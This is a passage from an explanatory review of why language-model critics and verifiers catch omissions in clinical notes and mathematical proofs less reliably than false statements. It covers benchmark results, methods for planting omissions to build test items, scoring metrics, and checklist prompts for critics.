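The researchers first needed notes with nothing missing. Public collections pair consultations with notes that clinicians wrote, but when the researchers had 98 of these notes audited against their transcripts, every one contained at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. So they repaired the notes themselves. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, three other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to correct the clinician's note.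 The repaired note was the "clean twin", the complete version from which they made a flawed one. To test the listing, they ran it blind on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. The researchers therefore also made partial removals, which left a fragment or a full restatement of the fact elsewhere in the note. The finished set has 500 pairs of notes. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202.

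The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the critic scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Fox and colleagues tried eight critics, covering every combination of three choices:

- check only that the transcript supports the note, or also check that nothing important is missing;
- answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10;
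- ask once, or ask eight times and combine the answers.

The eight scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best of them scored 0.690 when the fact was completely missing and 0.526 when a restatement of it remained.

Paired discrimination overstates how well a critic would do in practice, where there is no clean version of the note to compare with. On single notes, the two yes/no critics that checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. The scored critics flagged very few of either. None of the eight critics could separate the two groups at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, which the researchers considered the most a clinic could tolerate.

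The result varies somewhat with the setup. All eight critics ran on one GPT-family model, without reasoning and with a tight limit on answer length. When the researchers moved two of the designs to a Gemini model, omissions were still harder to catch than added content, but one design caught about 20% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%. Reasoning can't be switched off in that Gemini model, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement.

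### Changing the question, then changing the task

Telling a critic to look for omissions helped in a test by Fox and colleagues, but the critic was still barely better than guessing. It was part of their own production system, and its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help, as paired discrimination went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised paired discrimination to 0.556 and the catch rate from 16.4% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. This was the only wording change they tried that helped without raising false alarms.

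Asking eight times added an average of 0.036 to paired discrimination, and asking about completeness added 0.052. The researchers also used GEPA, which runs a prompt on examples, has a model read what went wrong, rewrites the prompt and keeps the rewrites that score better. Its best rewrite for the whole-note critic gained 0.004 on consultations not used in the rewriting.

More reasoning raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 for a plain critic that scores the whole note. But it raised discrimination on added and altered content even more, so the gap between the two kinds of error widened.

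The larger gains came from a different task. The researchers stopped asking whether anything was missing and had the critic work as follows:

1. List the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. This gives about 39 facts.
2. Drop facts that are duplicates or lack support, and grade the rest by how much they matter.
3. For each remaining fact, answer one question: does the note record it?
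4. Flag the note if any critical fact is absent.

This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The second method came by accident from one of GEPA's early searches, which had produced a prompt that mainly told the critic to list the transcript's facts and check each one. That prompt had scored poorly because the critic had no room to carry out the instruction. With a reasoning budget, the same prompt caught 36.9%, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

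| Critic | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Catch rate, omissions | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 17.4 |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 52.1 |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 15.3 |
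| List of facts, one check per fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.3 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 53.0 |

Balanced F1, calculated here in the last column from the two rates beside it, can be misleading when catch rates are this low. By that measure, the yes/no critic nearly ties with the best method and easily beats the list of facts, even though it flags a third of all clean notes. A critic that flagged notes by coin toss would score 50.

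The fourth row also shows that checking each listed fact works well for finding omissions but poorly for finding additions, because a false sentence in the note doesn't correspond to any fact on the list. A reviewer using this method still needs an ordinary critic to find errors of commission.

Two further experiments show which part of the procedure matters. In the first, an ordinary critic received the finished list of facts but still gave one score for the whole note. Paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Giving a separate verdict on every fact scored 0.786 on the same notes, so the list alone accounts for only about a third of the gain.

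Second, they compared two ways of combining the verdicts. One calculates coverage, here the share of listed facts that the note records, and flags notes below a threshold. The other flags any note that lacks a critical fact. With about 38 facts, one omission lowers coverage by less than three points. Coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, so no threshold separates them well. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions. The critical-fact rule caught 20.6% from the same verdicts.

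That rule depends heavily on grading facts by importance. Letting less important facts trigger a flag too raised the catch rate to 59.0%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 35.7%, because good notes often leave out minor facts.

There are reasons to discount these gains somewhat. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some results. A physician who reviewed ten notes on which the list-based critic and an ordinary one disagreed sided with the list-based critic every time, but that physician is one of the paper's authors. The benchmark was also built from lists of facts, so a critic that makes such lists should do well on it. Fox and colleagues respond that a simpler method, with different prompts and a different model making the list, scored about as well (0.801). That rules out a quirk of their prompts as the explanation, but the simpler method still uses a list of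 facts. Neither the list-based rule nor the single prompt works well when the omitted fact is restated elsewhere. The list-based rule caught none of those omissions, and the single prompt caught 4 of 57.

None of the thresholds still worked on real notes from commercial products. But when the list-based critic flagged a note with a verified omission, its explanation identified the missing fact in three quarters of cases.

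### A reviewer can question only what it can name

The three experiments share an explanation. A critic can check a written claim by reading it and asking whether it is true, but to check for an omission, the critic must first think of the missing item. Chen and colleagues describe finding the missing entry as "the authoring problem itself", and Fox and colleagues say that an omission leaves a critic with nothing to cite.

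This claim is broader than the one about attention, and it can be tested. If it is right, asking more firmly whether anything is missing should help little, and giving the critic specific things to look for should help a lot. Fox and colleagues found roughly that. The claim would also explain why letting GPT-5.1 reason closed the gap between judging and listing, since reasoning lets the model consider each candidate in turn. Attention may still partly explain why models miss literal deletions, but it can't be the full explanation, because neither improvement required a different kind of network.

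Naming the missing item isn't enough either. The critic with the full list of facts in its prompt improved only slightly until it had to answer for each fact separately, and even then it missed 63% of the omissions. When a panel checked errors that a related audit had reported in real notes, it upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. A wrong dose contradicts the transcript, but to confirm an omission, someone also has to decide that the fact belonged in the note. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with gaps in proofs.

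### Whether people do any better

If people also overlook missing content, the transformer architecture can't be the whole cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. A fault tree sorts possible causes into branches, such as a faulty ignition or fuel system, and ends with a branch for all other problems.

In one part of the study, mechanics looked at the full tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each of seven branches. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches. The causes on the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems". For example, if the first group had assigned 50 cars to the three branches and 5 to "all other problems", the second group should have put about 55 in the last category. In fact, the second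 group put far too few cars there. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

Later researchers named this the pruning bias. In an experiment from *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, participants who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully.

Fault-tree studies show that people overlook omissions, but not that they overlook them more often than errors, since none of the trees contained a wrong branch for comparison. A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closer to making this comparison. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages and edited an AI-drafted reply to each before sending it. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.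 On average the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician fixed all four.

Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians let each flawed draft through, while the other 25% to 35% dealt with the flaw. Fox and colleagues read the study as evidence that people catch omissions about as often as factual errors, and conclude that the asymmetry seems specific to machine critics rather than common to all reviewing. They rightly call the comparison indicative only, since a study with four flawed drafts and 20 readers could have missed a large difference. People who read quickly and trust what they read will also miss every kind of error at a similar rate, and 90% of these physicians described the drafts as trustworthy.

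Either way, a human reader is unlikely to catch the omissions that a critic misses. The fault trees also suggest that giving the critic a checklist is risky, because people tend to treat a tidy list as complete. If the list lacks an item, neither the critic working through it nor the person reading the critic's report is likely to notice.

### How mathematics differs

In the experiments with poems and clinical notes, the critic could have found the missing content in the original poem or the transcript. A critic checking the power equation solution has the problem and the four steps, and neither mentions base −1. A reference solution would help, but the solver may have used a different method that needs different cases. So the critic can't list what the solution needs the easy way, by copying facts from a source.

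What mathematics offers instead is that the cases often follow from the problem. Take a nonzero real base b and an exponent e for which the power is defined. If the power equals 1, so does its absolute value, and

$$|b|^{e}=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad e=0\ \text{ or }\ |b|=1.$$

So the only possibilities are exponent 0, base 1 and base −1, and for base −1 the solver must also check the exponent. (Base 0 never gives 1, leaving aside 0⁰.) A critic can derive these cases without remembering the trick with base −1 or looking at the solution. The critic can then ask whether any step treats base −1, which is easier to answer than a vague question about completeness.

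For n³ − n the derivation is even shorter, because division by 3 leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2. Reasoning closed the gap between judging and listing for compact rules like these. In other problems, the cases are harder to find. In the IMO problem about sums of rounded-down multiples of α, the split into even and odd m appears only after someone works out what n = 2 requires. A critic must solve part of such a problem before it can list the cases, and it can miss one for the same reason the solver did.

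On some problems, though, a critic may be able to do the mathematics for a missing case but not think of the case. For example, o3-mini-high skipped n = 2 in a Putnam proof but could handle it once someone pointed it out.

An omission in a proof can also be easier to expose than one in a clinical note. Leaving an allergy out of a note doesn't make any other sentence in it false, but leaving out base −1 makes the final answer false, and a critic can show this if it thinks to try x = 2. The critic loses this advantage when the claim also holds in the omitted case, as it does for n = 3k + 2, because the conclusion is still true.

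Mathematics also requires more complete coverage. A note that records 37 of 38 facts may still be good, and Fox and colleagues needed grades of importance to decide when an omission mattered. A proof of a claim about every integer that covers only two of the three remainders on division by 3 leaves the claim unproved for a third of the integers. The critic then only has to ask whether the intended reader could supply the missing case at once, not how important it is.

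## How to test a critic on omissions

To measure how often a critic catches omissions, an evaluator needs solutions that lack something and has to know exactly what each one lacks. Collections of natural errors seldom record that, so the practical approach is to plant the omissions:

1. Take a complete solution that an expert has checked, and list its obligations.
2. Delete one of them: a case, a condition, or the argument that rules out other solutions. Remove any other text that refers to it.
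3. Give the result to someone who didn't make the deletion, and have them confirm that it is flawed and still reads like something a solver would write.
4. Keep the complete version as the clean twin.
5. Make another flawed copy of the same solution, this time with a false statement where the deleted content was.
6. Show the critic one text at a time, in random order, and ask for a verdict and a reason. Count an omission as caught only if the reason names the missing item.

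### The power equation as a test item

A complete solution to the power equation might read:

1. A power can equal 1 only if its exponent is 0 or its base is 1 or −1.
2. The base is 1 at x = 1 and x = 4.
3. The exponent is 0 at x = 4 and x = 5.
4. The base is −1 at x = 2 and x = 3, where the exponent is 6 and 2, so both powers equal 1.
5. So the solutions are x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Besides deleting step 4, the evaluator also has to change step 1, which mentions base −1, and the answer, which includes 2 and 3. Striking only "or −1" from step 1 leaves a false statement, that a power can equal 1 only if its exponent is 0 or its base is 1, which (−1)² = 1 refutes. A critic that catches this error might still be bad at finding omissions. Also changing "can equal 1 only if" to "equals 1 if" avoids the problem and gives the familiar four-step solution, with the answer 1, 4 and 5.

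For the matched error of commission, the evaluator can keep all five steps but have step 4 claim that the exponent is odd at x = 2 and x = 3, so that neither value works. The answer is again 1, 4 and 5. A critic that solves the equation and compares answers will flag both flawed copies. If a critic flags only the copy with the false claim, it probably needs an incorrect line to detect the error.

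Some deletions should leave the final claim true, such as removing the case n = 3k + 2 from the proof that 3 divides n³ − n. Comparing answers doesn't help a critic find these omissions, so the catch rate for them should be reported separately.

The independent check in step 3 also has to deal with harmless gaps. In the solution to xʸ = yˣ, deleting the remark that x = 1 forces y = 1 leaves a gap that most readers would fill at once. If the checkers disagree about whether a shortened solution is flawed, discarding that solution is better than scoring critics on it.

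### How planted omissions go wrong

Deleted content may still be covered elsewhere in the text. Suppose a proof treats n = 0, even n and odd n separately. Deleting the case n = 0 usually leaves the proof sound, because 0 is even and the argument for even n covers it. If the evaluator labels the proof as flawed anyway, a critic that correctly accepts it will be marked as missing an error. This may be common in repetitive texts. In the clinical benchmark by Fox and colleagues, 44% of attempted complete deletions failed verification.

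An omission can also be easier to find when the solution still mentions the deleted content. If a proof announces three cases and treats two, the critic only has to count. Natural solutions can omit a case with or without announcing it, so an evaluator could make two flawed copies of one solution, one that announces the case but never treats it and one that never mentions it. The difference in catch rate would show how much the critic relies on the announcement.

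Deletions also leave traces in the text, such as a jump from "Case 1" to "Case 3", the words "in all three cases" above a list of two, or a symbol defined only in the deleted passage. A critic may object to one of these without noticing any gap in the mathematics. Having a language model smooth the text helps, but the evaluator should then put the correct original and the copy with the false statement through the same rewriting. Otherwise a critic could tell the flawed texts from the sound ones by their style.

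The hardest problem is that planted omissions differ from natural ones. Solvers forget cases that are hard to think of, whereas an evaluator can delete only cases that the solution's author thought of. Few people who sort integers by remainder on division by 3 forget a remainder, but many forget that the base can be −1 when solving a^b = 1. Deleting cases at random therefore probably produces too many easy items, so it is better to delete cases that solvers are known to miss.

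The bias can also run the other way, making planted omissions harder to catch than natural ones. The olympiad proof that ignored even m and the Putnam proof that skipped n = 2 were natural omissions, and both contained false statements that a critic could refute. A cleanly planted omission leaves no false statement to refute.

One precaution is to keep a small set of natural omissions, for instance from Hard2Verify, and check whether critics rank in the same order on it as on omissions made by deletion. Another is to start with an incomplete solution that a model wrote and have an expert add the missing case. The omission is then natural, and the repaired version serves as the clean twin. This takes far more expert time than deletion, because someone has to find the omission first.

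It also makes sense to plant omissions and added or altered facts in the same round of work. Fox and colleagues built all their added or altered facts in an earlier round than most of their omissions, so some of the gap between the two could have come from how the errors were constructed. When they kept only the omissions built in a uniform way, the gap for their best ordinary critic grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329, so construction doesn't seem to explain it.

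### Why ranking twins is easier than flagging one solution

A critic that scores a flawed solution below its clean twin may still fail to flag the flawed solution on its own. The comparison is a much easier test, even if the critic scores the two texts separately.

Suppose a critic gives each solution a score from 0 to 10. Its scores for sound solutions to different problems vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, because some problems are harder and some authors are terser. Rereading the same text changes the score by about 0.5 points, and an omission lowers it by 1 point on average. Within a pair, the problem and the author's style are the same, so only the rereading noise can reverse the order. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance of ranking the pair correctly is

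$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2\times 0.5}\right)\approx 0.92,$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

For a single solution, all of the variation counts, and its standard deviation is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. If the evaluator sets the threshold so that the critic flags 10% of sound solutions, the catch rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2.06}-1.28\right)\approx 0.21.$$

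The critic ranks 92% of pairs correctly but catches only 21% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A low score on a single solution could mean that a case is missing, or that the critic tends to give terse proofs low scores.

Fox and colleagues' best ordinary critic shows a smaller version of this effect. It scored 0.634 at ranking a note with an omission below its own twin, and 0.575 at ranking such a note below clean notes in general. Guessing would score 0.5 on both.

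The task is even easier if the critic sees the twins side by side, because the complete version includes the missing case. Ranking is still a useful diagnostic, since a critic that can't rank twins better than chance is unlikely to improve with a different threshold. But reviewers care about the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on single solutions.

### Scoring the results

Suppose a test set has 100 sound solutions, 50 solutions with a wrong statement, and 50 with an omission. A critic accepts 90 of the sound solutions and catches 45 of those with a wrong statement and 20 of those with an omission.

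| Flawed solutions | Caught | Catch rate | Sound solutions accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 65 | 65% | 90% | 75.5 |
| 50 with a wrong statement | 45 | 90% | 90% | 90.0 |
| 50 with an omission | 20 | 40% | 90% | 55.4 |

The pooled score of 75.5 looks respectable even though the critic misses most omissions. The score also depends on the mix of errors. With 90 wrong statements and 10 omissions, the same critic would catch 81 + 4 = 85 of the 100 flawed solutions, and its pooled balanced F1 would rise to about 87. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same critic very different scores only because their shares of omissions differ.

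The catch rate of 40% is probably too high. The critic objected to 10% of the sound solutions, so it presumably also makes baseless objections to some of the incomplete ones. In the power equation, for example, it might object to 0⁰, which never arises there. If baseless objections are equally common in both groups, about 3 of the 20 flags have nothing to do with the omission. Counting only the other 17 gives a catch rate of 34% and a balanced F1 of 49.

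This is why the critic has to name the missing item in its reason. For the power equation, "base −1 is never considered" and "x = 2 also works" should both count, since they point to the same gap. "The case analysis may be incomplete" should not, because a critic could write that about any solution. The evaluator should write down the acceptable answers before running the test. A second model can then compare the critic's reasons with those answers, as Kong and colleagues had one do, with a person checking a sample. Process reward models give no reasons, so the evaluator can only check whether they flag a defensible step.

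Fifty omissions is a small sample. With 20 caught, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%. The gap between 40% on omissions and 90% on wrong statements is far too large to be due to chance, but a second critic that caught 25 omissions might not be better than the first. To distinguish a 40% catch rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need nearly 400 omissions per critic, or somewhat fewer if both critics read the same items.

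### An early benchmark with missing steps

Three published benchmarks contain planted errors and include a category close to omission. The earliest is in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024). They used GPT-4 to turn correct solutions to simple word problems into flawed ones, each with one error in one step. The benchmark has 200 solutions for each of nine error types, including "missing step", where the solution lacks a necessary step.

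In these results, models often judged a solution with a missing step to be flawed without identifying the error as a missing step. GPT-4 judged 93.5% of these solutions flawed, about the same as its average for all error types and well above its 68.1% for calculation errors. But when six models also had to pick the type of error from a list, they judged 76.3% of the missing-step solutions flawed and picked "missing step" for only 2.9%. GPT-3.5 classified 100 of the missing-step solutions under several versions of the prompt. Of its 348 answers, 132 were "calculation error" and 4 were "missing step". Putting "missing step" first in the list didn't help.

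Some of those wrong answers are understandable, since skipping a calculation usually makes a later number wrong, which can fairly be called a "calculation error". The models also date from 2023. Another weakness is that the main results cover only flawed solutions. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, flagged 82.1% of solutions with a missing step, compared with 52.5% for GPT-3.5. But LLaMA-2-7B corrected only about 5% of solutions across all error types, which suggests that it was mostly objecting to everything. Its detection rate is close to meaningless unless the same test also includes correct versions of the solutions.

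The missing-step category is a poor stand-in for missing cases. In a word problem, the missing step is typically a piece of arithmetic, such as subtracting a discount. The solver does not have to rule anything out or cover a range of possibilities.

### PRMBench and missing prerequisites

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce errors of eight types. The benchmark has 6,216 items, including some correct solutions as a ninth category. The error type closest to omission is a missing condition or prerequisite, which has 756 items and covers absent premises, assumptions and conditions. In the example given for this type, the solver should have split the problem into cases but used the standard method instead.

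The score for each type is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for recognizing wrong steps. In this category, about 2.5 of 12.7 steps are wrong on average, so a critic that accepted every step would score roughly 45. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model prompted as a critic, scored only slightly higher, at 47.4.

| Type of error | Human volunteer | Average of 4 commercial models | Average of 14 process reward models |
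|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition or prerequisite | 81.6 | 61.6 | 54.4 |
| Statement that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| Theory used outside its domain | 81.3 | 70.4 | 56.3 |
| False statement made with confidence | 86.1 | 70.7 | 64.2 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 62.0 | 52.9 |
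| Redundant step | 80.2 | 64.6 | 50.5 |

The commercial models had their lowest average score on missing conditions, where they also trailed the human volunteer by the widest margin, 20 points. Unclear items therefore don't fully explain the difficulty, because they would have lowered the volunteer's score too. But the human scores come from one volunteer who judged only 50 items of each type, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

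The category only partly matches missing cases. The first wrong step comes on average at step 6.2, about halfway through. When a solver forgets a case, the conclusion is usually the first wrong step, so many of these items probably omit a condition that an intermediate step needs, such as a divisor being nonzero. Items also average 2.5 wrong steps, so a critic can earn credit for flagging later consequences without identifying what is missing.

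Whether missing conditions are harder to detect than other errors may depend on the subject. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 60.3 on missing conditions and 71.1 on contradictions between steps. On similar problem sets that Song and colleagues built for other sciences, it scored slightly higher on missing conditions than on contradictions, with 73.1 against 71.6 in chemistry and 72.9 against 71.1 in physics.

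Song and colleagues also found that a model can be good at choosing between solutions and still be poor at finding errors in them. They had process reward models pick the best of eight solutions to each problem and compared the results with the models' PRMBench scores. The rank correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was between −0.05 and 0.28, depending on the models and problems they included. Math-Shepherd's model had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven in the main comparison but picked correct solutions slightly more often than most of the others.

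### Socratic-PRMBench and incomplete decomposition

*Socratic-PRMBench* includes the closest match to a missing case, an error type called "decomposition incompleteness." The solver splits a problem into sub-problems but leaves out an important sub-problem or condition. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) labeled each step by the kind of reasoning it performs, such as decomposition, and planted 20 types of error in 2,995 solutions.

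Four of the 20 types involve incompleteness, and each can be set beside a type in which the corresponding content is present but wrong. These are averages over the five language models tested as critics (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini), on the same scale as PRMBench:

| Where the error is | Something is missing | Something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the problem into sub-problems | 68.2 | 65.9 |
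| Collecting definitions and principles | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| Premises of a deduction | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| Combining earlier conclusions | 76.6 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, missing content was harder to catch, by 2 to 15 points. But for splits, the row that matters most here, it was slightly easier. Nine of the eleven critics and process reward models scored higher on incomplete splits than on wrong ones. Redundancy was the hardest error to catch overall, but it matters little to someone looking for a forgotten case.

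This is evidence against the rule that omissions are always harder to catch, but it is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers planted the errors. They prompted GPT-4o to modify the question, adjust steps or add steps, and did not mention deleting any. The result had to lead to a wrong answer, and GPT-4o had to list at least one wrong step. If GPT-4o followed these instructions, an omission that leaves a true claim unproved could not enter the benchmark.

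In a differential equation example from Li, Yu and colleagues, the plan in step 2 leaves out using a given point to find the constant, so the constant stays undetermined and the final answer is wrong. A process reward model passed step 2 and flagged step 5, where the consequence appeared. Solutions with an error in the splitting step have 3.3 wrong steps on average, so a critic can score fairly well by catching consequences like this one.

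The "combining earlier conclusions" row is less relevant than it looks, because the solver has usually established a result and then left it out of the summary, so the missing content is still in the text a few lines earlier. In the power equation, for example, a solver might find x = 2 and x = 3 in step 4 and forget to list them in step 5. A critic can catch this by comparing the two steps.

Even so, Socratic-PRMBench is probably the best of the three to adapt. GPT-4o returned each item with the original correct steps beside the modified ones, so each flawed solution has a correct counterpart. An evaluator could go through the items in which the problem is split incompletely into sub-problems, keep those where the missing sub-problem is a case, and record that case. Critics would then have to name the missing case in each item.

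## Prompts that tell the critic what to look for

Most prompts for critics ask whether a solution is correct or which step is the first wrong one. Both questions are about the written steps. A prompt can instead list the kinds of omission and ask about each in turn, which takes almost no effort to try. It is harder to tell how much this helps, because experiments on such prompts count all kinds of error together.

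### Ordinary prompts

A critic can follow Hard2Verify's prompt for judging every step and still accept the incomplete proof about n³ − n. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses this prompt unchanged for the baseline critic in its experiments.

Prompts about the whole solution give the critic more room to catch a missing case. The simplest one that Naik and colleagues tested tells the critic that a solution is correct if and only if it is logically sound and reaches the correct final answer. A critic could reject the four-step solution to the power equation on either ground, but it would have to solve the equation itself or notice that step 4 doesn't follow from step 1. Another of their prompts, First Error Finder, tells the critic to read from the beginning and stop at the first incorrect or unjustified step, but it also warns against treating an insufficient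 argument as a complete proof. That warning might make the critic check the last line more carefully.

A critic that checks the final answer by substitution won't find a lost solution at all. *Grading the Graders* (2026) puts the reason in symbols. Let P be the property that a solution must have and C the set of values that the solver proposes. The answer is correct if every value in C has the property, and complete if C contains every value that has it:

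$$\text{correct: } \forall c\in C,\ P(c)\qquad\qquad \text{complete: } \forall x,\ P(x)\Rightarrow x\in C.$$

Neither statement implies the other. In one of the paper's experiments, the problem was to find the values of a for which a function's maximum on the interval from 0 to 2 equals 3. The answers were 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2, which passed the substitution check. In the power equation, proposing only 1, 4 and 5 would also pass. Repeating the check, or doing it more carefully, would not reveal the missing values, because the check substitutes only the proposed ones.

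### Prompts that name omissions

Some prompts mention missing content. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that asks the critic to find issues and sort them into categories, including "Omission / Incompleteness", which covers missing steps, incomplete justification and parts of the question that the solver never addressed. But a category mainly helps the critic classify an issue it has already found.

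The rubric that Guo and colleagues gave their judge is closer to a checklist. The judge must enter 0 or 1 for every type of error, and a single 1 marks the whole proof as incorrect. The example for boundary neglect is a proof that √x is differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1 that doesn't check x = 0. (The claim fails there because the slope 1/(2√x) grows without bound as x approaches 0.) The entry for incomplete proofs mentions a missing converse, base case or logical bridge.

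The word "completeness" in a prompt can also mean something narrower. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) filtered out bad solutions before comparing the style of good ones. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compare the final answer with the key and then check completeness, meaning that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. This check still applies to the steps that are present. The filter's verdicts were right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, judged against GPT-5.4 with people settling the disagreements. That figure covers every kind of error, and comparing final answers already removes any solution whose omission changes the answer.

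### A checklist for the five kinds

The quick tests for the five kinds of omission fit into a short prompt:

> Read the whole solution before judging any of it. Then answer these five questions in writing. For each one, quote the line that settles it or write "no line".
>
> 1. **Cases.** Wherever the solution splits into cases, what possibilities does the problem allow? Work them out without using the author's list. Which line treats each one?
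> 2. **Special values.** What happens at 0 and 1, at the ends of each range, when two variables are equal, and where the condition of a theorem fails?
> 3. **Division.** What does the solution divide by or cancel? Which line shows that it isn't zero or, in an inequality, what sign it has?
> 4. **Symmetry.** If the solution assumes an order or says "without loss of generality", does the claim stay the same when you swap any two variables?
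> 5. **Solutions.** Does each listed value satisfy the original problem? Which line rules out every other value?
>
> For each "no line", name the missing item and try to supply it. Reject the solution if the item changes the answer or makes the claim false. If the problem asks for a proof, also reject it if the intended reader could not supply the item at once.

Here is what a careful critic would write about the four-step solution to the power equation:

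| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cases | Step 1 lists base 1 and exponent 0. A power can also equal 1 when the base is −1. No line treats this. |
| Special values | The base is 0 at x ≈ 1.38 and x ≈ 3.62, where the power is 0. Between them the base is negative, and no line mentions that. |
| Division | None. |
| Symmetry | None assumed. |
| Solutions | 1, 4 and 5 all work. No line rules out other values. |

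Supplying the missing case adds x = 2 and x = 3, so the answer changes and the critic rejects the solution.

A less careful critic could answer the first question without finding anything. If it takes its list of possibilities from step 1, it finds two possibilities and a line for each. The prompt tells it not to use the author's list, but it has already read that list, so one drawn up from the problem before the critic sees any solution would be safer. The fifth question could still reveal the missing case, because no line excludes other values, whichever list the critic uses. But "No line rules out other values" isn't a useful finding by itself, because a critic could write that about many acceptable school solutions. The critic has to try to prove that nothing else works, and that attempt fails at base −1.

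For the proof about n³ − n, the first question leads the critic to the omitted case n = 3k + 2, but the critic can't tell from the checklist whether the omission is an error.

No published experiment appears to have tested a checklist like this on omissions alone. On clinical notes, most rewordings of the prompt barely helped an ordinary critic find missing facts. The closest evidence from mathematics comes from Naik and colleagues' prompts, but they did not separate omissions from false statements.

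### How critics talk themselves past an error

Naik and colleagues tested two models that were at the frontier at the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The critics judged model-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three human-graded datasets. The study relied most on IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 solutions that experts marked from 0 to 7. Naik and colleagues counted a proof as sound only if it scored 7, both there and in ProofBench, which has similar marks. The third dataset, ProofArena, has yes-or-no labels.

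Across datasets and three general prompts, the critics' balanced accuracy (an ordinary average, unlike balanced F1) ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The prompt that demands a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3%, mostly because the model began to reject sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that step-by-step checking may make a critic miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent local problem.

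That strict prompt also brought the share of flawed proofs accepted close to zero for most models. A critic that rejects nearly everything would also accept few flawed proofs, so the researchers wanted to know whether the critics had found the actual error.

When they read GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on flawed proofs it had accepted, they found two kinds of failure that they say are common to all the models. In the first, the critic repeats the flawed argument and approves it. For example, one proof combined inequalities invalidly, and the critic copied that step into its own reasoning without investigating it. In the second, the critic supplies a missing argument and then accepts the proof as though its author had included that argument. For example, one proof had an incomplete case analysis, and the critic invented the central justification that was missing.

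Both habits can make a critic miss omissions. A critic that repeats step 1 of the power equation copies its two-item list and, like the solver, misses base −1. A critic that supplies what is missing would probably check n = 3k + 2 silently, find that n³ − n is a multiple of 3 there too, and accept a proof that never mentions the case. Mathematicians reading proofs also fill gaps without recording it.

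### Proof Repair and the other prompts

To find prompts that counter these habits, Naik and colleagues took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, of which 140 were flawed. The dataset doesn't record what is wrong with each proof, so they had GPT-5 Mini describe the errors using a correct proof and the grading rubric, and they inspected 15 of the 140 descriptions. They then had Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, write and revise general prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. They wanted a set of prompts such that, for every flawed proof, at least one led the critic to the right error. In a separate query, GPT-OSS-120B compared each critique with GPT-5 Mini's description.

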